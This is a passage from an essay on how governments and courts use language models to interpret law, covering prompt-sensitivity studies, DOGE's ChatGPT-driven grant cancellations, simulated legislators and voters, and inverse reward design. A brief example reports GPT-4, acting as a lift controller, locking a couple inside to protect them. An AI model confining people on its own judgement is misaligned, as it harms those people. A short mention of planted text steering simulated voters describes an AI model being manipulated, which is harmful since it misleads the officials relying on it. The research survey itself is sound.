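Even these explanations can change when more documents appear. In 2021 Murphy found little to suggest that ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later the Royal Commission described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The new settlement Beach approved included a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because the government settled, no trial tested that claim against individual officials.

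These cases can't show how often automated decisions depart from the law. They came to light because the harm was large or repeated, and because someone found lawyers to challenge it. A mistake that costs each family £5 a month may never reach a court, and a mistake that pays people too much may not either. Governments also seldom hold inquiries into systems that work properly. Five failures can't show which causes are most dangerous. For example, many programmes with savings targets may have obeyed the law, but nobody has counted them.

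The figures also measure different things. Colorado's 900 are incorrect rules, the Dutch 40,000 are parents, and Australia's 433,000 are people with invalid debts. Dividing those 433,000 people by the 866,857 cases that Robodebt was to examine would not give a valid error rate, because the cases are possible overpayments from only the first three financial years, and the government later added five more.

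A debt could be invalid even if the amount was right. The government withdrew debts because averaging couldn't prove them, without first establishing that each person had been paid correctly. Some people's debts had already been recalculated from better evidence, and the 2026 settlement has a separate category for those who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected. At the time of the 2021 settlement, about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action were ineligible for money. Murphy noted that their debts had mostly been based on payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied.

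To measure its error rate, an authority would have to take a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody complained about, and have lawyers redo them by hand. The lawyers would have to agree on the right answers. In Chaplin's case, the tribunal, the majority in the Federal Court, the dissenting judge and the High Court gave four different accounts of how to treat his wages. Three of these accounts led to the same debt of A$806.16, so a reviewer who checked only the amount would have missed most of the disagreement.

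## Language models that read the law

Having lawyers redo thousands of decisions by hand, or asking a court what a clause means, is slow and expensive. A language model can answer a question about a clause in seconds at almost no cost, and some judges and officials have started asking models such questions. How much the answers help depends on how well they indicate what legislators and voters intended.

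### What a model's answer measures

A language model estimates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next in a text. Suppose an official enters the heating grant clause, describes the mother whose April wages arrived on 31 March, and asks the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether her March income was below £1,500. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and would then usually print "yes".

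The 0.7 is only the model's probability that the next word is "yes". It depends on the training text, on later training that teaches the model to follow instructions, and on how the official phrased the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, warn against treating the number as the chance that "yes" is correct, and test whether it even roughly matches the share of people who would say "yes".

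Purushothama and colleagues think that when a model explains a word, it probably draws more on what people have written about that word, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions, than on how they use it. For "income in a month", those writings could include tax guides that define income for quite different purposes.

At best, then, the answer estimates how ordinary readers understand the words. That would suit a textualist, although one who wants the meaning at the time of the vote should be wary of it for an old statute, since much of the training text is probably recent. The answer is evidence of what the enactors meant only if they used the words in the ordinary way, and it reveals very little about what they would have decided if someone had told them about early paydays. It also can't reflect a drafter's note or a floor manager's promise unless the training text contained it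 or the official supplies it. If she does, the answer depends on which records she chose and how much weight each gets.

### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

The idea became well known through *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, an insurance case in a US federal appeals court (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). A child was hurt on a sunken trampoline that a contractor had installed with a retaining wall and a wooden surround. The contractor's insurance covered "landscaping", which the policy did not define.

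The court decided the case without defining "landscaping", because the contractor had stated in his application that he didn't install playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. But one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, had already spent many hours on the word, as he described in a separate opinion. Dictionary definitions differed. If landscaping has to be natural, it excludes paths and lights. If it has to be decorative, it excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping. The trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he couldn't explain why. Eventually one of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning. The answer described changes to land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", such as planting trees or installing paths, fences and water features.

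Newsom's main argument was that models should be good at predicting how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. In a passage that AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes, he suggested only that models might provide "additional datapoints" to use alongside dictionaries, canons and context.

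Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether someone threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained". A dictionary is less helpful with a phrase than with a word. This time he put the same question to several models repeatedly to see how much the answers varied (Greenberg Traurig (2024), *'Sequel' Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation*). But the court's opinion began from its duty to follow its earlier decisions, whether or not the judges agreed with them (Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*). So a model's answer did not decide either case.

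The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel had made a similar argument about contracts. According to Purushothama and colleagues, they held that models could be a reliable and cheap guide to ordinary meaning, and that models need not be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. That standard is fair because judges can choose between dictionaries, and lawyers in Martínez's experiment often misjudged what lay readers would think.

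Some linguists prefer a corpus, a searchable collection of real texts, to a language model. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* argues that the size of a model's training data does not make it better than corpus tools. Someone who searches a corpus for "landscaping" can show a court every sentence behind the result. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert also object that models offer a kind of artificial intuition rather than evidence that other people can inspect and reproduce.

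ChatGPT's definition also left open the hard question in the trampoline case, which is whether landscaping includes a trampoline even if it can be practical as well as decorative. The official with the heating grant would have the same problem if she asked for the ordinary meaning of "income" and got a sensible definition that didn't mention dates.

### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama and colleagues tested how well models answer questions like this. They used 138 invented insurance disputes from an earlier study by Brandon Waldon and others, in which about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States judged whether a policy covered a loss. Each dispute received around 30 answers. Purushothama and colleagues gave the disputes to 15 models, each in nine wordings. The plainest wording asked whether John was covered, "yes or no". The others reversed the options, added a "not",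 asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered answers labelled A and B. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, and included GPT-4.

The 15 models and 138 disputes make 2,070 combinations, and the model gave the same answer under all nine wordings in only nine of them. When the researchers asked the largest Llama model whether it agreed that John was *not* covered, rather than whether it agreed that he was covered, the share of disputes in which it treated the loss as covered shifted by 46 percentage points.

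The figure of nine makes the models look worse than they would be in sensible use. Several of the 15 models were very small, and three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes even under the plainest wording. Some of the questions, such as whether they disagree that John is not covered, would also confuse people, and the researchers had no human answers to those versions for comparison. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Still, even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were fully consistent only 33% of the time.

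GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Under the plainest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. They predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% figure is generous because the researchers chose the cut-off between yes and no after seeing the human answers.

In one case that GPT-4 misjudged, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. GPT-4 had been asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", which describes a bath well enough, so it may have overlooked that paint isn't water. An official could cause the same mistake by drawing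 attention to the wrong word in a benefits clause.

Two smaller studies, which Purushothama and colleagues also describe, found similar problems. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five disputes from Hoffman and Arbel, who had used 20, and the answers varied considerably. Waldon and others used two disputes to show how easily a user could get the answer they wanted by making small edits to the question. This weakens the claim that models are hard to misuse. A ministry that wanted to count money received could try several wordings and report the one that supported it. Publishing its wordings in advance and reporting all the answers would make this harder, but most users don't do this.

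Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested whether a model decides cases as judges do. They gave the May 2024 version of GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had previously given to 31 American federal judges. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy affected the judges more than precedent did, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. An authority that wants rules applied evenly might prefer the model for that reason. But the experiment tested how the model handles an existing precedent, and nobody has ruled on early paydays under the heating grant.

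### When the models know the law too well

Vague terms can be tested differently, by asking for a number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 500 Americans and 26 language models from 2024 and 2025, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the amount they considered legally reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered the "legally reasonable" version 20 times and was told to give a number without any reasoning.

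The models' answers usually fell within the range of the human answers, but there were statistically significant differences on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of these differences were large.

| What is a reasonable amount? | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
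| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs here that the models lean towards governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to detect this. They also report that the models' answers were slightly more like those of men, white people, graduates and people over 45. For example, on their measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people without a bachelor's degree.

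The paper describes the models' typical answer as never wildly different from the human one, which is hard to accept when the models' answer to one question was 90 days and the human answer was 10. The models may have been recalling a legal rule, since American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Similarly, nearly all of them gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, which is the figure in several states' laws. A model that recalls existing rules may know more law than the people in the survey, but that makes it a worse substitute for them. If an authority asks such a model what "a reasonable time" means in a new statute, the answer could be a number taken from an existing law.

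The models also disagreed with each other much less than people did. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' developers use similar training text and methods. This makes disagreement between models a less reliable sign of doubt than the earlier discussion implied, because models may share the same mistake. Suppose five models each have a 20% chance of misreading a clause. If their errors were independent, all five would misread it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If they always made the same errors, all five would misread it 20% of the time. The real figure is somewhere in between, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence of a correct reading than it would be if the errors were independent.

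### Tests on newer models

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more consistent. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but can still give implausible answers.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, rather than interpret statutes themselves. The models' scores were consistent but correlated only weakly with the average score from three human graders (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". However, the human graders barely agreed with one another about how comprehensive the reasoning was, so no grader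 could reliably match their scores on that measure. The models did much better at detecting whether a given element was present, matching the human labels 96–98% of the time.

A deeper problem with testing interpretation is that lawyers often don't agree on the right answer. *Generative Gap Filling* avoids this problem by using gaps in contracts, where lawyers agree that the goal is to find the term the parties would have written. They have no such agreement about statutes. If a model counts the mother's wages in the month they arrive, a purposivist would call that an error, but a textualist wouldn't.

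### Five models and fifty-six rules

If nobody can say which reading of a law is right, an authority can at least find out where readers disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The paper examines whether different models apply the same rules in the same way, using the written principles that AI developers train their systems on rather than statutes. One such principle is that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity".

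The researchers began by putting GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a person or to let one come to harm. They told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. It locked the couple in the lift to protect them. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let the couple out under the same rules, because keeping them there might do more harm.

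To measure disagreement, He and colleagues gave several interpreters the same rule and the same conversation, and asked each whether the AI system's response complied. If a share p of them answer yes, the disagreement, or entropy, is

D = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)],

in units called bits. If five interpreters all agree, D is 0. If they split four to one, it is 0.72, and if they split three to two, it is 0.97. The maximum is 1, for an even split.

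The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They tested each rule on 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, using a panel of five openly available models that Alibaba, Meta and Google released between June 2024 and April 2025. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations.

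These rules are much vaguer than most benefit law, so the percentages don't show how often models would disagree on the heating grant. But the method would be easy to apply to the grant. An authority could give a panel of models the clause and 1,000 past claims, then check the claims with a D above zero. Like repeated encodings of one clause, this method would miss the early paydays if every model chose the same reading.

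### Two ways to make the models agree

He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. The first was to give every model instructions on how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal practice, two of which resembled textualism and purposivism while the others came from canons. They tested each instruction on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The models usually disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many of the 12 improved agreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but few improved it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

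This works partly because the instruction already settles the question. He and colleagues found many conversations in which a model judged that a response complied with the rule under the narrow instruction but broke it under the broad one, or the reverse. Two authorities that gave opposite instructions could therefore both get more agreement from their panels, yet reach opposite results for the same family. Without any instruction, all five models tended to read broadly, so an authority that gives none still ends up with a method of interpretation it didn't choose.

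The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one, Qwen2.5 from September 2024, applied each wording under all 12 instructions to simulate 12 different readers. In one version, the researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the small model with a reward for wordings that reduced disagreement and stayed close to the original text. They tested the best results on 5,000 new conversations.

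| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
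| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 readers dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.413 bits. An average of 0.033 bits is equivalent to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations. Small edits produced these large reductions, and most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions did not see a substantial change in meaning.

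The torture rule did change, though. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture. A cake recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but whether it discourages and opposes torture is debatable. Much of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to promote it, which almost any reply satisfies. Whoever wrote the original rule might have wanted the stronger duty. He et al. acknowledge that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee that the result matches the rulemaker's intent. The 12 readers were also one model with 12 sets of instructions, so a panel of different models or people might still disagree about the new wording.

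The heating grant shows that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Replacing "income in a month" with either "money received in the month" or "money earned for the month" would nearly eliminate disagreement about early paydays. The measure can't distinguish between these two changes, although one pays the mother twice as much as the other. An authority also has no power to rewrite a statute, but it could use the method to draft guidance or suggest an amendment. The legislature could use it before a vote.

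### Ambiguity collapse and the need to decide

While He and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as something to reduce, Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more worried about losing it. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one legitimate meaning and bypasses the argument through which people would normally choose one.

Officials also choose one meaning of an unclear law every day, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. People can put any number of questions to the same model at almost no cost, so a single tendency in its answers affects a huge number of decisions. People are also more likely to accept a model's polished answer as final than to treat it as one opinion. Finally, a model's answer lacks the named author and the procedure for objecting that a court or agency decision normally has.

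They list nine possible harms, several of which matter for benefits. The official may never learn that the law could be read another way. A model may force a borderline case, such as a 19-year-old with a Saturday job, into "dependent" or "not dependent" when a person would have noticed that she didn't fit either label well. Its answer may depend on a value judgment that looks like a neutral fact about language. If the authority stores the first answer and reuses it, that reading can become the standard one without anyone approving it. The power to decide what the law means also moves from people who answer to the public to the companies that design and train the models.

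This argument is mostly conceptual, with examples, and it doesn't show how often these harms occur. The paper accepts that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. The mother needs to know this month whether she'll get £200, and a careful essay on the two senses of "income" wouldn't help her. Hand-written code, such as the one-line program for the grant, reduces the law to one meaning at least as thoroughly. A language model could even be an improvement because, unlike that program, it can list the possible readings when an official asks.

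Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose changes to how developers train models, how institutions use them, what the screen shows, and how a system handles a question that leaves too much open. All these changes are meant to make the system alert people to ambiguity. For the grant, the model could report that the wages count in March on one reading and in April on the other, and apply the reading the authority has already published. The mother would get her decision on time, and she and the official would both know which reading it depended on.

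But if a model raises doubts too often, officials will stop reading them. Suppose the two readings treat the paydays of 2 households in 100 differently, and a model flags 90% of these households and 10% of the rest. It would flag about 11.6 households in every 100, but only 1.8 of those would involve a real dispute about meaning, so about five flags in six would be false alarms. Asking about the clause once, before the system goes live, would be more efficient than asking again with every claim.

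### Library books, grants and regulations

Public bodies' use of models has already shown that the question they give a model may differ from the legal question they must decide, a problem the experiments don't cover.

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to look for library books depicting "sex acts" so that it could comply with a state law. The law referred to a detailed definition of "sex act" in the state's criminal code, but the district reportedly asked only whether a book contained a description or depiction of one. ChatGPT's answers could therefore have reflected a different definition. They could also have been wrong about a book's contents, which someone could check by opening the book. Because nobody reviewed every book by hand, the district had little chance of catching either mistake.

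The largest documented case involved the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American agency that funds research, museums and films. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had put descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They did not give ChatGPT a definition of the term, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

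*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes some of the results. ChatGPT classed a whaling museum's grant as DEI because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. It did the same for a film about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. For a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy, its only explanation was "#DEI".

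On 7 May 2026, a federal court in New York ruled for the grant recipients. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, held that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal power to choose which grants to end. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations (Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026)).

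The government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's output. In the passages Ascher quotes, the judge answered that DOGE had "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt, and defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion", and had then adopted the explanations it received. The classifications were therefore the government's own. An authority that uses a model to refuse heating grants should expect a court to treat the refusals as the authority's own decisions.

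Nobody had asked the model to read a statute; it applied a criterion that came from presidential directives. The statute that set up the endowment if anything favoured the opposite result, since one of the purposes it lists is to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities. It also specifies what may happen when a recipient fails to fulfil a grant's purposes, and this does not include mass cancellation by a new administration. A model that applied the DEI question with perfect consistency would still have produced unlawful decisions.

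Other tools are used to answer questions about statutes. Ascher reports that Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy set out plans in November 2024 to cut federal regulations with the help of AI, and that DOGE and other agencies have since tried to use language models for this. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that one DOGE tool was meant to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that statutes no longer required, with the aim of removing around half. At the housing department, the tool had reviewed more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that it had misread the law in several places.

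Ascher argues that agencies should use models only where responsible officials can properly check the work. That is difficult when there are 1,000 sections to check in a fortnight. He suggests that models could more safely help officials review research, set out competing views or look for weaknesses in a draft regulation, because a person reads the result before anyone acts on it.

Even an accurate answer about whether a statute requires a particular regulation could mislead. When legislators deliberately leave a matter to a minister or an agency, they usually require some rule without specifying which. Suppose the heating grant statute had left the minister to define income, and the minister had defined it as money earned. The statute wouldn't require that definition, because it would also have allowed money received or an average over several months. A tool that removed every regulation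 the statute didn't require would delete the definition, and officials would then be unable to calculate the grant.

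## Predicting what legislators or voters would have chosen

A language model's explanation of a clause can show, at best, how ordinary readers understand the words. Researchers have also used models to predict how particular people will vote. If such predictions were accurate enough, an authority could estimate how the enactors would have decided a case their statute doesn't cover, and program that answer. Posner's imagined legislators and Elhauge's estimated preferences use the same idea, but software could apply it to every member of a chamber or to thousands of voters.

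### Simulated legislators

To predict how the legislature would have treated early paydays under the heating grant, the authority would have to:

1. choose which members to simulate
2. write a profile of each one from their votes, speeches and background
3. describe early paydays to the model and ask how each member would answer
4. count the answers.

The first step brings back the dispute about whose votes mattered. Researchers have tested the others on real votes.

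In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) used a language model to simulate 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each profile included the member's party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model evaluated each bill from the perspectives of a member who trusts their own judgement, one who follows their constituents and one who follows party leaders. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other simulated members were shown the results. With GPT-4o mini, the system predicted 91–92% of votes correctly. The best of five earlier methods got 86.5% with little training data and 91.7% with more, so simulation helps most when members have short records.

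Removing the information about districts barely changed the accuracy, but removing the leaders' votes lowered it to 81%. The model's training data may also have included information about some of these votes. To check this, Li and colleagues swapped the names of members with opposing views, and accuracy fell only to 90%. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't matching names to memorised votes, although it could still have used training data about how the parties split on a bill. Li and colleagues don't compare the system with simply assuming that members vote with their party, which would probably do well in the House.

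The European Parliament is harder to predict because it has many parties. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members in 47 votes from 2024. They gave the model each member's name, age, country and party, plus anonymised speeches from the debate. Their best version scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect and always guessing "for" scores 0.666. It almost never predicted abstentions, and it did worst on groups at the far left and far right.

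When the researchers gave the same model no identity, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals. After they replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite, it supported 32. When a statute is silent, there are no speeches to give the model because nobody debated the question. Someone at the authority would have to write the arguments for counting money earned and for counting money received, and could change the result by writing one side better.

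Errors also matter more when they favour one side. Suppose 400 members would have voted 210 to 190 to count money earned, and the simulation gets 8% of them wrong. If the error rate is the same on both sides, the predicted result is about 208 to 192. If all 32 errors are among the 210, the prediction is 178 to 222 and the authority chooses the wrong reading. Kreutner and colleagues found lopsided errors in their model, which predicted too many votes in favour.

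Predicting a recorded vote also differs from predicting how members would have settled a question nobody raised, because by the time members vote, leaders have chosen the bill and negotiated its terms. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) points out that the House simulation forecasts individual votes and leaves out the bargaining that forms coalitions. Members might have agreed to pay the mother with the early payday only in return for a lower income limit. Models could debate the matter with each other, but *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research in which such debates drifted towards left-leaning positions even when the models had opposing identities.

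A better test would use statutes with a gap that the same legislature later filled. Researchers could hide the amendment, ask the simulation how members would fill the gap, and compare its answer with the amendment. *GPS-Bench* (2026) runs a related test on whole bills. It reconstructs the people involved from public records, tests predictions of whether the bill passes and what follows, and reports every score beside that of a trivial guess.

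### Simulated voters

For a ballot measure, the authority would survey some voters, use their answers to build models of individual voters, use those models to predict answers to the new question, and add up the predictions. Because the ballot is secret, the authority would also have to estimate who voted for the measure.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested predictions of this kind with 267 volunteers in Brazil. During the 2022 presidential election, the volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The most accurate model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time and three others about 70% of the time, compared with 50%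 for random guessing.

The models generally did better than a rule that assumed people on the left always chose Lula's policies and people on the right always chose Bolsonaro's. But they were given only details such as each person's age, education and political views, and none of that person's earlier choices, so they were predicting what similar people would choose. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates.

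Adding model predictions to a random sample of the volunteers also let the researchers estimate the aggregate preferences of all 267 more accurately than they could from the sample alone. An authority could use this method to make a small survey more accurate. However, the volunteers weren't representative of Brazil's population, and choosing between two policies is easier than deciding which month a wage belongs to.

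A model can predict average opinions correctly and still make mistakes that matter. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes work by Bisbee and others in which simulated survey answers matched the population's averages but varied much less than real answers. Nearly half of the estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from those in the human data, and in a third of cases the relationship was reversed. In the heating grant initiative, the outcome depended on whether the 25 voters who wanted "money received" would accept "money earned" as their second choice. A model that makes voters too similar could easily mispredict that second choice.

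*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where real people send software agents to deliberate for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion and rank proposed statements. The platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the researchers examined it.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means practically identical) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and similar opinions can still be accurate if the users agree. But the result suggests that the model fills gaps in its notes with its own usual answer, which is a serious problem if the authority wants to know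 about a detail such as early paydays. Habermolt's users can correct what an agent writes for them, but most people who voted on a law decades ago can't.

People can also write text designed to push a system towards one view or suppress others, a weakness that Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. An authority that builds simulated voters or legislators from campaign material would need to guard against this, especially once campaigners know how it uses their documents.

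### What people want and what is good for them

A simulated voter might predict how someone would vote or judge which vote would serve that person best. Political theorists call a representative who takes the first approach a delegate and one who takes the second a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) compared the two approaches using 100 invented American voters.

As a delegate, the model predicted each voter's answer. As a trustee, it scored the benefit of "yes" and "no" to that voter from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year periods. In one version, the researchers added up the scores as

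u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + δ⁴u₄ + δ⁵u₅,

where δ is the weight on the future. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while "no" scores 60 and then 50. If δ is 0.5, "no" wins by 108 to 98. If δ is 0.9, "yes" wins by 261 to 244. Whoever sets δ can therefore decide the vote.

The table shows the share of the invented voters who supported four policies.

| Policy | Claude Sonnet, delegate | Claude Sonnet, trustee | GPT-4o mini, delegate | GPT-4o mini, trustee |
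|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 63% | 96% | 65% | 100% |
| More immigration | 59% | 77% | 64% | 100% |
| Higher minimum wage | 36% | 28% | 68% | 99% |
| Higher tariffs | 63% | 99% | 64% | 3% |

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees move closer to expert opinion where experts agree, and closer to the model's default views where they don't. Tariffs fit the first part of that conclusion poorly, because the researchers count free trade as a subject on which experts agree, yet almost all of Claude Sonnet's trustees favored higher tariffs.

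The models also disagreed as delegates, with one predicting that 36% of the same 100 people would support a higher minimum wage and the other predicting 68%. Because the people were invented, nobody can check which prediction was closer. An authority that wants to know what the legislators or voters would have chosen needs a delegate, because a trustee's answer is partly the model's own policy judgement.

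### The text as evidence of a goal

Inverse reward design is a more formal way to use a text to estimate what its authors wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed it for robots in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, with only dirt paths and lawns in mind. The robot then comes across lava, to which her formula gives an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive into the lava.

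A formula that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass. Alice's choice of formula is therefore no evidence that she thinks lava is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as

P(stated goal | true goal, expected situations) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is how well, on average, the behaviour produced by the stated goal serves the true goal in the situations the author expected. β represents how good the author is at choosing a formula. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal.

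| Inverse reward design | Equivalent for a statute |
|---|---|
| Stated reward function | The enacted text |
| True reward function | What the enactors wanted the law to do |
| Other reward functions Alice could have written | Other wordings the drafters could have used |
| Training environment | The cases they had in mind |
| Prediction of the robot's behaviour | How they expected officials to apply the text |
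| β | How carefully they drafted it |
| Lava | A case they didn't foresee, such as an early payday |

Suppose the grant clause had read "money received in the month", and legislators were equally likely beforehand to want wages counted by payment date or by month of work. If they pictured only people with fixed paydays, "received" and "earned" would have produced the same grants for those people. The choice of "received" is then no evidence of what legislators would have wanted for early paydays, and the probability of each option stays at 50%.

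Now suppose they had studied early paydays before they chose the word. Let V be 1 for the wording that matches their goal and 0 for the other, and let β be 2.2. They would be about nine times as likely to choose the matching word (e²·² ≈ 9), so the probability that they wanted to use the payment date rises to 90%. The same text can therefore be strong evidence of what its authors wanted, or no evidence at all, depending on which cases they considered. A drafter's list of test cases could be more useful than a speech about the law's aims.

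In computer simulations, robots that used this method and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that followed the formula literally. All the robots did worse when they relied on software that could mistake lava for the target. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect robots to do better by asking the designer questions.

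They also found that worst-case planning depends on which outcome the robot compares its options with. A robot can often avoid risk by staying on familiar terrain, but an authority has no such neutral option. Paying looks risky if the authority compares its options with not paying, while refusing looks risky if it compares them with a family being able to heat its home.

The parallel fails when a text has many authors. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, but a legislature may have no single goal. Suppose the word "income" was a compromise between legislators who wanted to count money earned and others who wanted to count money received. The method might assign each goal a 50% probability, just as it would for one author whose wishes were unknown. More evidence could show what the one author wanted, but for the legislature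 it would only confirm that the two groups disagreed.

The formula also assumes that authors choose the words they expect to work well, but legislators may choose words that will get enough votes. A more complicated model could give each member a separate goal and simulate the bargain, but someone would have to decide who could block the bill. Inverse reward design seems best suited to a technical clause that one drafter wrote and nobody contested.

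### Objections to acting on a prediction

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) accept that a model might someday represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they object that voting does more than reveal preferences. It also gives citizens control over the people who use power in their name, and it gives the losers a result they can check and therefore a reason to accept it. People can change their minds by arguing with opponents before a vote, while a model that extrapolates from their earlier answers treats their opinions as fixed.

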